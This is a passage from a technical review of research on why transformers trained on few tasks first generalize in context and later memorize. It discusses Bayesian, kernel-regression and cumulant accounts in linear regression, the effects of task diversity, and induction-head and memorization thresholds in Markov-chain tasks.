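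Both descriptions can be true. Suppose the two predictors are 0.25 apart, and a network's distance from ridge falls from 0.30 to 0.20 while its distance from dMMSE falls from 0.40 to 0.25. The network is now closer to ridge than before, as Raventós and colleagues would report, but its relative distance has risen from 0.3 to 0.4. We cannot infer from this rise whether the distance to ridge will ever start to grow.

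Runs at K = 256 and 512 are also not strong evidence about what happens far above the threshold. In the smaller network of Raventós and colleagues, the threshold was above 2,000 tasks, and they too saw networks turn back towards dMMSE at K = 512. The threshold may differ in the newer experiments, since it depends on the network and on the noise, which was only an eighth as large. The earlier runs that did not turn back lasted up to two million steps.

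The two groups also report different growth rates. Raventós and colleagues found that the time of closest approach to ridge grows as K^0.47, which is slower than linear. Wurgaft and colleagues measure a later event, the point where the network is equally close to both predictors. If both results hold in the same network, the turn away from ridge begins relatively early, but the rest of the move to memorization takes longer as K grows. The Bayesian model describes only the balance between the two predictors, so it has no formula for the earlier event.

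### Plateaus and the learning rate

If memorizing has a lower loss, the model predicts that p eventually reaches 1. With a constant learning rate, however, relative distance often levelled off before reaching 1, most clearly at K = 256 in the urn task. This weakens the prediction that every network will eventually memorize.

Wurgaft and colleagues suspected that the constant learning rate was the cause. They drew what they call a rough parallel with a 1984 result by Stuart Geman and Donald Geman, who showed that a random search is more likely to find the best solution if its randomness decreases slowly. When they decreased the learning rate in proportion to the inverse square root of time, some networks followed the predicted curve more closely. Since the curve leads to dMMSE, these networks also lost their ability to generalize sooner.

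The effect was fragile. In regression, it appeared when the learning rate rose to its maximum over the first 500 steps, but not when the rise took 5,000 steps. In longer runs, the plateau came back. The switching times at K = 256 and 512 come from runs with a shrinking learning rate, which may be why they fell behind the prediction. The formula does not include the learning-rate schedule, whose effect Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge as a departure from optimal behaviour that their assumptions do not cover.

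### How Bayesian is the model?

Raventós and colleagues call a network that generalizes above the threshold non-Bayesian because it deviates from the best predictor for its training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that whether the network is Bayesian depends on the prior. A learner that initially prefers simple predictors can be right to choose G even though M has a lower loss. This position is consistent, but it makes the claim that networks are rational hard to refute, since the strength of the preference is a fitted parameter.

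The model is also not fully Bayesian, because its weight p depends on training but not on the prompt. A fully Bayesian learner would also use the prompt to decide between M and G. In the earlier regression example with stored tasks w = 1 and w = −1, suppose that training has left odds of 55 to 1 in favour of M and that the prompt contains 16 examples from the new task w = 0.5. These examples are about 650 times as probable under G as under M, so a fully Bayesian learner would shift most of its weight to G and estimate w at 0.53. The published formula keeps 98% of its weight on M and estimates w at 0.99.

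A fully rational learner would keep its ability to solve new tasks for longer than the published model allows. The fits used only prompts from training tasks, so they did not test the formula on new ones. Wurgaft and colleagues list extending it to new tasks as an important next step. They also note that their settings allow just two main strategies, while Park and colleagues found four in Markov chains. They identify the relation between code length and how hard it is to implement a predictor in a transformer as a crucial weakness.

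Comparing outputs may also miss differences in what a network has inferred. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) point out in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* that two different sets of beliefs about the hidden task can lead to the same average prediction. Suppose the only example in a two-dimensional regression prompt is x = (1, 1) with y = 1. One prior can lead to a posterior over the weights w with a single broad peak around (0.5, 0.5), and another to a posterior with several separate peaks and the same average.

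Aswadi and colleagues instead let the transformer continue a prompt many times and estimate the task from each completed sequence. In the urn task, the estimate is the proportion of each type of ball. The spread of these estimates shows which tasks are plausible under the network's predictions. With this method, they found both the task-diversity threshold and transient generalization in urns, regression and Markov chains, so neither phenomenon is an artefact of comparing predictions. The same method could test whether a transformer near the switching time divides its probability between the stored tasks and the full distribution, as the mixture formula implies.

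## Kernel theory and generalization as incomplete memorization

Turnbull and Simon argue that in linear regression, the generalizing predictor is approximately an unfinished version of the memorizing one. A learner that has picked up only the simplest parts of dMMSE already behaves much like ridge regression, and learning the remaining parts destroys its ability to handle new tasks. Their argument does not require the two predictors to be rival hypotheses, as in the Bayesian model, or separate mechanisms, as in accounts based on competing circuits. Turnbull and Simon derive this result for kernel regression, a classical method whose learning curve theorists can calculate, and then test one of its consequences in transformers.

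### Kernel regression and spectral bias

Kernel regression makes predictions by comparing a new input with the training inputs. Here each input z is an entire prompt, with its N examples and the query $x_q$ joined into one long vector. A kernel function k(z, z′) measures the similarity of two prompts, and the prediction is a weighted sum of similarities:

$$f(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, k(z, z_i)$$

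Training on n prompts sets the coefficients $a_i$ but never changes the kernel, whereas a neural network can develop new internal features during training (feature learning). Turnbull and Simon use kernels that depend only on the lengths of the two vectors and their dot product. These kernels have no attention mechanism and no built-in way to distinguish the numbers that are inputs from those that are labels.

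Every kernel has a set of eigenfunctions, uncorrelated functions of the input that serve as building blocks for the target. Each has an eigenvalue λ that determines how early the kernel learns it. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, give an approximate formula for the share of an eigenfunction that kernel regression learns from n examples:

$$\text{share learned} = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \theta}$$

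Without regularization, θ takes the value that makes all the shares add up to n. The total is thus fixed at one unit per training example, so a larger share for one eigenfunction leaves less for the others. Eigenfunctions with larger eigenvalues get their shares first, an ordering called spectral bias. Suppose a kernel has ten eigenfunctions with eigenvalue 1 and 1,000 with eigenvalue 0.001.

| Training examples n | Share learned, eigenvalue 1 | Share learned, eigenvalue 0.001 |
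|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

### Splitting the memorizing predictor into polynomial terms

With unlimited training prompts, kernel regression converges to dMMSE, the predictor with the lowest training loss. To find out what it learns from a limited number, Turnbull and Simon needed the kernel's eigenfunctions for regression prompts. They adapted a method from *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025), which assumes that the kernel gives each higher polynomial degree much less weight than the one below it. The eigenfunctions are then polynomials in the prompt's numbers, with any part that lower-degree polynomials can express removed, and those of lower degree have larger eigenvalues. Turnbull and Simon have not proved this in general, but their predicted eigenfunctions closely matched numerical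 ones for four kernels.

The weight of each eigenfunction φ in dMMSE is the average of yφ(z) over the training prompts, where y is the correct answer. Most of these weights are zero. Reversing the sign of every number in a prompt reverses the sign of the answer, so eigenfunctions of even degree have zero weight. The answer is also linear in the query, so an eigenfunction can contribute only if it contains the query exactly once.

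At degree 1, the only such term is the query by itself. Its weight is the mean of the K training tasks, $\bar w$, so the learner predicts $\bar w \cdot x_q$ without using the examples.

At degree 3, the query can combine with one input and one label. The important combination uses the sum $S = \sum_i y_i x_i$. Since $y_i = w\cdot x_i$ plus noise, and each component of the inputs has variance 1/d in this setup, S is on average (N/d)w. It is therefore a noisy estimate of the task, up to a known factor. After learning degree 3, the kernel predicts

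$$f_3(z) \approx \bar w\cdot x_q + \frac{d}{N+d+1}\left(S - \frac{N}{d}\,\bar w\right)\cdot x_q$$

The formula contains the mean of the training tasks but no individual task, so it also works for a task the learner has never seen. It resembles ridge regression, which multiplies S by $(X^\top X + \sigma^2 I_d)^{-1}$. In a long context, $X^\top X$ is close to $(N/d) I_d$, so the ridge estimate is also nearly a fixed multiple of S.

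The main terms at degree 5 contain two copies of S, and those at degree 7 contain three. Their weights depend on averages of products of task components, and these averages describe finer details of the training tasks. The higher-degree terms shift the estimate towards the stored tasks.

The earlier example with training tasks w = 1 and w = −1 shows this process in one dimension. Let every input be 1, with σ² = 0.25 and N = 4, and let u be the average of the four labels. The dMMSE estimate is then tanh(16u), a steep curve that is close to −1 for almost all negative u and close to 1 for almost all positive u. The table gives the polynomials in u that best approximate the correct task on training prompts. The right column gives their values for a noise-free prompt from the new task w = 0.5.

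| Highest power of u | Mean squared error on training tasks | Estimate for the new task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0588 | 0.471 |
| 3 | 0.0138 | 0.673 |
| 5 | 0.0052 | 0.799 |
| all (dMMSE) | 0.0001 | 1.000 |

The best linear rule, u/1.0625, is the ridge estimate. Adding each further power of u lowers the error on the training tasks and moves the estimate for the new task further from 0.5. A single learner that fits a single target more and more closely can therefore generalize first and memorize later. In this sense, transience is an effect of underfitting, since the network generalizes only until it fits its training distribution.

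### How close degree 3 comes to ridge

For finite N, the sum S fluctuates around its average, so the best multiple of S is smaller than it would be otherwise. If the training tasks have a mean of zero and labels have no noise, the average estimate after degree 3 is

$$\frac{N}{N+d+1}\,w$$

With d = 5 and N = 7, the learner captures 7/13 of the task, or 54%. With d = 3 and N = 96, it captures 96%. The fraction it misses is also the fraction of the variance in the answers that it fails to predict. In the first case this is 46%, even though seven noise-free examples determine a five-dimensional task exactly and ridge regression would make almost no error.

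The approximation is also poor in the setting of Raventós and colleagues, with d = 8 and N = 16. On new tasks, the best degree-3 rule would have a squared error of about 2.9 beyond the label noise, compared with about 0.3 for ridge. Their transformers came close to ridge at high K, so they must have learned more than the degree-3 terms.

Turnbull and Simon identify a degree-5 term that helps on all tasks by correcting for the particular inputs in the prompt. It captures a further fraction N(d+1)/((N+d+1)(N+d+3)) of the task, raising the total from 64% to 85% for d = 8 and N = 16. Other degree-5 terms encode details of the training tasks, so the kernel learns helpful and harmful terms at the same degree. Turnbull and Simon conjecture that networks with feature learning often learn the helpful term earlier than a kernel would.

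They estimate that a kernel needs about N²d²/2 training prompts to learn the degree-3 terms, because it first learns roughly that many degree-2 functions, which have larger eigenvalues but don't help predict the answer. The estimate is about 610 prompts for d = 5 and N = 7, and about 41,500 for d = 3 and N = 96. Doubling the context length quadruples the estimate.

This is better read as a scaling rule than as a forecast. For d = 4 and N = 4, it gives 128 prompts, but in an experiment of that size, the learner needed about 4,000 before it did better than dMMSE on new tasks. It needed this many although the kernel in that experiment left out the even-degree functions that are supposed to cause the delay.

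### Cumulants

Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first is the mean and the second is the variance, or the covariance matrix in several dimensions. The third measures its skewness, or lopsidedness. The fourth, related to kurtosis, measures whether extreme values are more or less common than in a Gaussian with the same variance. In one dimension, with mean 0 and variance 1, the fourth cumulant is the average of w⁴ minus 3. For the two tasks 1 and −1, it is 1 − 3 = −2.

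A Gaussian's cumulants beyond the mean and covariance are all zero, but a finite sample has nonzero higher cumulants by chance. Their entries typically shrink as $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of tasks, so quadrupling $K$ halves them.

Turnbull and Simon prove that the full third cumulant of the training tasks first enters the memorizing predictor at degree 5 and the fourth at degree 7. They also show that dMMSE becomes exactly ridge regression if the K stored tasks are replaced by a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, which the ridge regression then uses. Unlike the approximation that stops at degree 3, this result holds for any context length.

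The two predictors therefore differ because the training tasks have higher cumulants that a Gaussian lacks, and because their mean and covariance differ somewhat from those of the full distribution. Both differences shrink as K grows. On this view, a large K helps because it makes the training tasks more Gaussian, and a well-chosen smaller set could do the same.

### Learning curves without feature learning

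Turnbull and Simon first trained a kernel on K = 16 tasks with d = 5 and N = 7. Over 20 runs with up to 50,000 prompts, its errors closely followed the theoretical curve, and its error on new tasks fell as it learned the degree-3 term. The later rise in error on new tasks appears only in the theoretical curve, which extends to 10^12 prompts. They adjusted the inputs of each prompt so that $X^\top X$ was exactly a multiple of the identity. With this adjustment, ridge regression is a degree-3 polynomial, so the experiment avoids the large gap calculated above for these values of d and N.

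To reach the memorization phase, they switched to random-feature networks, which are two-layer networks with a random, frozen first layer, so training changes only the output weights. With d = 4, N = 5 and K = 8, the error on new tasks dropped below that of dMMSE between 10^5 and 10^6 prompts. The error was lowest when the network had fully learned the degree-3 term, and it rose again after about 10^7 prompts as the network learned a degree-5 term.

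Here transience occurs in a network whose hidden features cannot change, so it does not require circuits to form. Transformers may still use circuits to do the same thing more efficiently.

In the most surprising experiment, Turnbull and Simon used just four training tasks, with d = 3 and N = 96, and adjusted them to have a mean of exactly zero and an identity covariance matrix. Four such tasks always form a regular tetrahedron, for example (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). A random-feature network began to generalize after about a million prompts and did so almost perfectly. It had still not memorized the four tasks when training ended after nearly 10^9 prompts.

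The result comes from a single run, and Turnbull and Simon expect memorization eventually. The tetrahedron does have a nonzero higher cumulant, the third, because the product of the three components is 1 for every task above. Memorization is slow here partly because the weights of the memorizing terms shrink as 1/N and this context is long.

They also varied K from 1 to 1,024 with random tasks, d = 8 and N = 15. On new tasks, the networks performed about as poorly as dMMSE up to K = 4 and then improved until about K = 64. This reproduces the benefit of task diversity without attention or feature learning. However, they stopped training once a network came close to the best degree-3 solution, so the results show how well that solution generalizes at each K, not which networks would have memorized with more training.

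*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a kernel with a feature learner on nonlinear tasks. More task diversity narrowed the gap between performance on trained and new tasks for both. The kernel's gap narrowed partly because it got worse on the trained tasks, while the feature learner's narrowed mainly because it improved on new ones.

### Changing the cumulants in transformers

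If higher cumulants drive memorization, removing them should delay it even if K stays the same. Turnbull and Simon tested this with 12-layer transformers trained on K = 256 tasks, with d = 8, N = 16 and noise variance 0.25. Each run lasted 300,000 steps, with 64 prompts per step. All the task sets had zero mean and identity covariance. One set was drawn at random. The others paired each of 128 vectors with its negative, which makes the third cumulant zero, and a numerical search then adjusted the vectors to reduce the fourth.

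| Training tasks | Size of third cumulant | Size of fourth cumulant | When the transformer memorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws | about 1.6 | 5.2 to 5.7 | earliest |
| Mirrored, fourth cumulant reduced | 0 | 2.39 | later |
| Mirrored, fourth cumulant removed | 0 | at most 0.002 | not during the run |

All three transformers first approached ridge regression. The two mirrored sets give the cleanest comparison, because the random set also differs from them in its third cumulant and has no mirrored pairs.

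Neither the number of tasks nor the storage they require easily explains these results. A network needs to store only 128 vectors and a rule about signs to represent either mirrored set, so a theory based on storage would predict that the network memorizes both sets earlier than the random draws.

A difference in the loss gap ΔL is harder to rule out. Ridge has the same training loss on all three sets, because its average squared error depends only on the mean and covariance of the tasks. The loss of dMMSE could still differ if some sets contain tasks that are easier to tell apart. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the onset of memorization at equal ΔL.

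Other work has found a similar order of learning outside regression. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, trained transformers on natural language and found that they stopped improving on interactions among a few words while still learning interactions among many. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) reports that early in training, networks do well on artificial data that shares only the low-order statistics of their training set, but later lose this ability. This decline resembles the transience of ridge. Neither result concerns a choice between in-context and in-weights learning, though.

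The kernel theory comes from one recent preprint and covers only linear regression with Gaussian inputs. Its learning-curve formula failed in tests with d = 1. In item-label classification, copying can answer every training prompt, so it is not obvious that copying is an unfinished form of recall. Turnbull and Simon believe that the generalizing solution is a low-degree part of the memorizing one in other settings too, but they do not try to show this.

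### Similar tasks and different tasks

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, give another reason to doubt that K is the right measure of diversity. They varied how different the training tasks were from one another by drawing them as unit vectors within an angle φ of a fixed direction. At φ = 15° the tasks were nearly alike, and at 180° they covered the whole sphere. Each prompt used a newly drawn task, so a training run included about 7.4 million tasks.

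With d = 10, N = 50 and no label noise, ten-layer transformers trained on tasks from a region of the sphere with an angle below about 120° did well on new tasks from that region but worse outside it. Above 120°, they did about equally well on the whole sphere. Label noise with a variance of 0.25 moved the transition to about 135°. Millions of distinct tasks were therefore not enough for full generalization when the tasks were too similar.

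The transition stayed near 120° when Goddard and colleagues changed the dimension or used two or three layers, whereas the threshold in K found by Raventós and colleagues rises with dimension. The share of the task space that training covers does not explain the angle, because a region of 120° contains 75% of the sphere in three dimensions and 94% in ten. In logistic regression, a classification task, the transition came at about 135°. When the tasks were small nonlinear networks, it came at about 60° or 135°, depending on how the researchers drew the network weights.

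An ideal Bayesian learner that assumed all tasks came from the training region would choose an answer near the edge of that region when given a task outside it. The transformers did better than this once φ reached 45°, although such a region covers less than 1% of the sphere in ten dimensions. As in the kernel theory, they generalized because they had not learned the optimal predictor for their training tasks. Early in training on narrow regions, their loss matched that of a network given only the component of each input along the central direction. The mean task points in that direction, so this fits the kernel's first phase, in which it learns the mean task.

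The kernel theory partly explains why training on tasks from a narrow region fails. At degree 3, the learner can recover a task only along directions where the training tasks vary enough, and tasks from a narrow region vary little along the region's central direction. But the theory does not predict a sharp change at 120°.

Goddard and colleagues then varied the angle and the number of tasks, from K = 4 to K = 2,048, in 480 models. With too few tasks, the models failed even on new tasks from the training region, especially when the region was wide and the tasks were far apart. With many tasks in a narrow region, they generalized within it but not beyond. The models generalized to the whole sphere only when they were trained on many tasks from a wide region.

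*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) instead defines diversity by the low-dimensional subspaces that contain the tasks, and also finds that models can generalize to tasks that had zero probability in training. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) report that performance depends on how well the covariance of the training tasks matches that of the test tasks. They derived this for a simplified form of attention and confirmed it in nonlinear transformers. If the match is poor, more diverse training tasks can worsen test performance.

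## Markov chains with a speed threshold and a capacity threshold

Describing a transformer trained on Markov chains requires more than two predictors. The network can memorize or generalize, and it can do either using how often each state occurs in a sequence or how often one state follows another, which gives four strategies. Park and colleagues showed that their transformers moved between these strategies as K and training time changed. Gibson and colleagues then traced the circuits behind the strategies and examined what sets the two thresholds in K.

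### Four strategies

Suppose there are three states, A, B and C, and two training chains. One chain steps forwards (A to B, B to C, C to A) with probability 0.8, and the other steps backwards with probability 0.8. In both chains, staying in place and stepping the other way each have probability 0.1. The context is A B C A B C A B C A, and the network must predict the next state. The table uses Gibson and colleagues' names for the strategies.

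| Strategy | What it uses | Next is A | Next is B | Next is C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | state counts in the context | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2-Gen | pair counts in the context | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 1-Mem | state counts and the stored chains | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2-Mem | pair counts and the stored chains | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

1-Gen adds one to each state's count and predicts in proportion to the totals, regardless of the current state. 2-Gen counts only the states that followed the earlier A's. B followed all three, so its probability is (3 + 1)/(3 + 3).

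The memorizing strategies average the stored chains in the same way as dMMSE averages stored regression tasks. If the current state is i and the training chains are equally common, the probability that the next state is j is

$$P(j) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathcal{L}_k\, T^{(k)}_{ij}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathcal{L}_k}$$

where $T^{(k)}_{ij}$ is chain k's probability of moving from i to j, and $\mathcal{L}_k$ is the likelihood of the context under chain k. 2-Mem calculates the likelihood from the transitions. Each of the nine transitions is eight times as probable under the forward chain, which makes the odds in its favour about 134 million to one. 1-Mem uses only how often each chain visits each state in the long run. Both chains spend a third of their time in each state, so 1-Mem can't tell them apart and averages them.

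Random ten-state chains differ in their long-run frequencies, so 1-Mem can identify them, but it needs more context than 2-Mem. With 128 chains, Gibson and colleagues calculate that 2-Mem gets close to its best performance after about 100 states and 1-Mem after about 1,000. 2-Gen catches up with 2-Mem only after about 10,000 states, because it has to estimate every probability from the context.

2-Gen does better on a new chain. Suppose the context comes from a chain that steps forwards 50% of the time and backwards 30% of the time. With enough context, 2-Gen gives B a probability close to the correct 0.5 after an A, while 2-Mem settles on the stored forward chain and gives 0.8. Park and colleagues found that, with many states, the stored chain nearest to a new one is usually a worse guess than the average of all stored chains. A longer context therefore makes the memorizing strategies worse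 on new chains, as with dMMSE.

Park and colleagues ran two tests to find out which strategy a network used. In one, they shuffled the context, which destroys the information in pairs of adjacent states but keeps the state counts. The error rises only if the network was using pairs. In the other, they took the transition table implied by the network's predictions on a new chain and compared it with the K training tables and with K fresh random tables. If the nearest training table is at a KL divergence of 0.2 and the nearest fresh one at 0.5, the score for memorizing is 1 − 0.2/0.5, or 0.6. A network that doesn't use memorized chains should score about zero.

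### Behaviour as a mixture

Near the boundaries between strategies, a network can resemble more than one of them. Park and colleagues therefore described its predictions as a weighted average:

$$p_{\text{network}} \approx \sum_{a} w_a\, p_a, \qquad w_a \ge 0, \quad \sum_a w_a = 1$$

The sum runs over the four strategies. For every K and training time, the weights are those that minimize the squared difference between the sum and the network's predictions, and the fits were almost perfect. The same weights, fitted only to sequences from training chains, also predicted how the error on new chains rose and fell during training, which is stronger evidence for the description than the fits themselves.

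Moving weight between 2-Gen and 2-Mem in the mixture can change the error on new chains a lot while changing the training loss little. In the three-state example, both give B a probability of about 0.8 after a long context from the forward chain, so moving weight between them has almost no effect on the prediction. On the new chain above, moving half of the weight from 2-Gen to 2-Mem changes the prediction from 0.5 to 0.65.

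With 64 chains, the main weight moved from 1-Gen to 2-Gen early in training. After about 1,000 steps, it began to move slowly to 2-Mem, which predicts the training chains better, and the error on new chains rose. Park and colleagues could also reconstruct training tables from individual neurons in the MLP after the network had returned to memorizing, but not while it was using 2-Gen. This suggests that the weights reflect a change inside the network, not only in its outputs.

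The mixture weights can also depend on context length. With 32 chains, the error on new chains first rose and then fell as the context grew. Park and colleagues attribute this to a mixture that shifts with context length. A single weight for each K and training time can't describe such a network at every position in the prompt.

Changing the data moved the boundaries between phases. With two states instead of ten, 2-Gen almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains. A two-state table has only two free probabilities, compared with 90 for a ten-state table, so the network has much less to memorize per chain. In another experiment, the 1-Mem phase disappeared when each token encoded the latest transition as well as the current state, which let the network count pairs without first building an attention circuit to find them. Apparently, 1-Mem occurs in the usual sequence because it is easier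 to learn than 2-Mem.

The mixture describes these changes but doesn't explain what causes them. To find the causes, Gibson and colleagues examined the circuits in a similar two-layer transformer, using ten states and context lengths of up to 256. They found that training could follow three different courses.

| Training chains K | Order of strategies |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | 1-Gen, then 1-Mem, then gradually 2-Mem |
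| About 94 to 7,000 | 1-Gen, then abruptly 2-Gen, later 2-Mem |
| Above about 7,000 | 1-Gen, then 2-Gen, with no return to memorizing expected |

### The first threshold

2-Gen depends on an induction head. Its first layer attends to the previous state, and its second layer attends to the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state. Gibson and colleagues counted a network as having reached 2-Gen if the share of second-layer attention on those following states exceeded 0.45 within 10,000 training steps. They found that networks began to pass this test at a K of about 94.

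They explain this threshold by a competition between 1-Mem and 2-Gen, for which they write the network's prediction as a gated mixture of two circuits, a and b:

$$\hat\pi \approx \vartheta\,\hat\pi_a + (1-\vartheta)\,\hat\pi_b$$

Here $\hat\pi_a$ and $\hat\pi_b$ are the probabilities the circuits give to the correct next state, and the gate ϑ lies between 0 and 1. Under the loss −log $\hat\pi$, gradient descent changes the gate in proportion to

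$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial \vartheta} = \frac{\hat\pi_a - \hat\pi_b}{\hat\pi}$$

The gate moves towards whichever circuit currently predicts better. It also controls how fast each circuit learns, because circuit a's gradient is proportional to ϑ and circuit b's to 1 − ϑ.

Suppose the memorizing circuit a gives the correct state a probability of 0.3 and the unfinished generalizing circuit b gives it 0.2. With ϑ = 0.5, the mixture gives 0.25, and the learning signal for b is multiplied by 0.5/0.25, or 2. Once the gate moves to ϑ = 0.9, the mixture gives 0.29 and the factor falls to 0.1/0.29, or 0.34. Circuit b then learns at about a sixth of its earlier rate, even if it would have become the better predictor. If the gate adjusts faster than the circuits do, a small early lead can determine the outcome.

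The slower circuit in this model also loses its training signal, unlike the predictors in Chan, Chen and colleagues' gated model. The first threshold therefore depends on learning speed, as in Nguyen and Reddy's classification model. Gibson and colleagues offer the equation as an intuition, since a transformer has no such explicit gate.

This competition implies that networks near the threshold should have one of two outcomes. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks with K = 94 and different random seeds, and each network either reached 2-Gen early or had still not reached it after 50,000 steps. Those that miss it early are unlikely to reach it later, because they move from 1-Mem to 2-Mem, which has a lower training loss than 2-Gen.

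The researchers tested in two ways whether speed sets the threshold. In one, they reduced the gradient on the first layer's attention to the previous state to a tenth of its normal size. This slows the formation of the induction head without changing what the network can compute. They also trained for ten times as many steps to allow for the slower learning. The threshold roughly doubled, to around 190 chains. The onset time need not double or increase tenfold, because the smaller gradient affects only one part of the circuit.

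In the other intervention, the network received a learned vector that identified the chain that generated each sequence. This sped up memorization because the network no longer had to infer the chain. The threshold rose about tenfold, to around 900 chains. In control runs, each intervention changed the speed of its target circuit and had little effect on the other circuit.

The reduced gradient has the smaller effect but provides clearer evidence. It leaves the achievable losses unchanged, so only a difference in the course of training can explain its effect. Identifying the chain speeds up memorization but also makes it more accurate, since 1-Mem often can't identify the chain from 256 states. Some of the tenfold increase could therefore come from a lower achievable loss.

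### How long the induction head takes to form

Memorization slows down as K increases, but above the first threshold the onset time of 2-Gen does not depend on K. To explain the onset time, Gibson and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer with attention but no MLPs, trained on an unlimited supply of chains. Two numbers dominate its training: the strength of the first layer's attention to the previous state, and β, the strength of the second layer's matching.

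On the plateau where the network uses 1-Gen, both numbers are close to zero. Training does not stall there, because weak correlations in the data reward each half of an induction head even without the other. For example, the state that will come next is slightly more likely than average to have occurred just before the current one, which rewards attention to the previous state.

A similar hint rewards matching. Before the first layer becomes selective, its output at each position is an average over all states so far. At a position whose state tends to follow the current state, this average contains slightly more of the current state than usual. The excess at position i is of order 1/i, and adding it up over the context gives

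$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{c}{3}\cdot\frac{H_N}{N}, \qquad H_N = 1 + \frac12 + \cdots + \frac1N \approx \log N + 0.58$$

where c is a positive constant that depends on the distribution of chains. β grows steadily until it is of order 1, and then the induction head forms abruptly. The onset time is therefore proportional to about N/log N. Increasing the context from 256 to 1,024 states multiplies it by about 3.3, compared with 4 in Nguyen and Reddy's model and 16 if the time grows as N².

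The simplified network followed this rule, as did a transformer with relative position weights and no MLP in its first layer. In a separate experiment, the researchers removed the hint about the previous state by resampling the second-to-last state of each sequence. As their theory predicts, attention to the previous state then grew as t² instead of in proportion to t.

The rule holds only when the network makes one prediction at the end of each context and is trained by stochastic gradient descent. If it predicts every state in the sequence, as language models do, the onset time grows as N/(log N)². When such a network was also trained with AdamW, the onset time was nearly constant, probably because AdamW rescales gradients, which cancels their dependence on N. The theory failed for rotary position encoding, which marks positions by rotating the vectors that attention compares. Gibson and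 colleagues measured the two thresholds in networks that predict every state, train with AdamW and use rotary encoding. For those networks, the theory explains why the induction head appears abruptly but not when.

### How long generalization lasts

Between the two thresholds, 2-Gen is transient. Gibson and colleagues measured its duration from the sudden drop in loss at its onset until the training loss fell below that of the ideal 2-Gen predictor, which a network can achieve only by memorizing something about its training chains. They took the median over four seeds for each K and found that the duration follows

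$$\Delta\tau_K \propto (K_2^* - K)^{-2}, \qquad K_2^* \approx 7{,}000$$

As K approaches $K_2^*$, the duration goes to infinity. For 1,000 and 6,000 chains, the law gives

$$\frac{\Delta\tau_{6000}}{\Delta\tau_{1000}} = \left(\frac{7000-1000}{7000-6000}\right)^2 = 36$$

With six times as many chains, generalization lasts 36 times as long. This ratio leaves out the linear offset in the published curve. Near the threshold, the result depends strongly on the estimate of $K_2^*$, as the table shows.

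| Training chains K | Duration if K₂\* = 6,500 | Duration if K₂\* = 7,000 | Duration if K₂\* = 7,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3,000 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 5,000 | 13 | 9 | 6.8 |
| 6,000 | 121 | 36 | 19 |

(Each column gives durations relative to K = 1,000.)

The second threshold is an extrapolation. No finite training run can show that a network will never memorize, and Gibson and colleagues note that the loss keeps falling slowly at high K. They made a second estimate by counting memorized chains, defined as those on which the network's loss was at least 0.001 below that of the ideal 2-Gen predictor. They chose this margin because networks trained on an unlimited supply of chains showed chance differences of about that size. The share of memorized chains followed an S-shaped curve during training, and they used the curve to estimate its final level. They projected that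 networks trained on more than about 256 chains would memorize only some of them. A straight line through the estimates reaches zero at about 5,000 chains.

The two estimates roughly agree, but both depend on extending fitted curves beyond the data. At K = 6,000, one predicts a long period of generalization and the other predicts that the network never memorizes any chain. The count also shows that memorization can be partial, since a network can do better than 2-Gen on average while still treating many of its training chains as new.

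A finite $K_2^*$ contradicts the Bayesian and free-energy accounts in the form given so far, because both predict eventual memorization at any finite K. But a real network may be unable to represent the ideal memorizing predictor, as Carroll and colleagues suggested for dMMSE. If the best memorizer it can represent is no better than 2-Gen, the memorizer's loss advantage ΔL is zero, and neither account predicts a switch to memorization.

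With this change, the log-odds formula of Wurgaft and colleagues can produce a similar law. The predicted switching time is proportional to $\Delta L^{-1/(1-\alpha)}$ if the complexity gap stays roughly constant. If $\Delta L$ falls linearly to zero at $K_2^*$, then $\alpha = 0.5$ gives an exponent of −2. However, $\alpha = 0.5$ was only the value used in the earlier illustration and may not be right for these networks.

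### What limits the number of stored chains

The transformer's size makes a storage limit plausible. It has about 91,000 weights, based on its published dimensions. Each chain has 90 free probabilities, so 1,000 chains have 90,000, about as many as the network has weights, and 7,000 chains have 630,000. The network doesn't have to store them precisely, though, since it only needs to predict better than 2-Gen does from at most 256 states.

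To find the bottleneck, Gibson and colleagues traced how the network carries out 2-Mem. The first MLP turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the context into a task vector, which identifies the chain. The second MLP then combines the task vector with the current state to produce the prediction. When the researchers replaced one sequence's task vector with one from a different chain's sequence, the network's predictions followed the other chain's table.

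They then built a minimal model of this circuit without attention. Let $x_i$ represent the state at position i. After n states, the task vector v and the output scores z are

$$v = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\text{MLP}_1(x_i, x_{i+1}), \qquad z = \text{MLP}_2(x_n, v)$$

$\text{MLP}_1$ is an encoder and $\text{MLP}_2$ is a decoder. The encoder has to be nonlinear. If the vector for a pair were the sum of one vector for its first state and another for its second, the average would depend only on the state counts, and long contexts from the forward and backward chains in the three-state example would produce the same task vector.

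The threshold for each design was the largest K at which the model's training loss fell below that of 2-Gen. Adding a second hidden layer to the encoder made almost no difference, but adding one to the decoder raised the threshold from around 100 chains to between 1,000 and 10,000. The threshold also grew roughly exponentially with the size of the task vector below 100 dimensions, the number of entries in a ten-state transition table. The main difficulty therefore seems to be retrieving the right table once the network has identified the chain.

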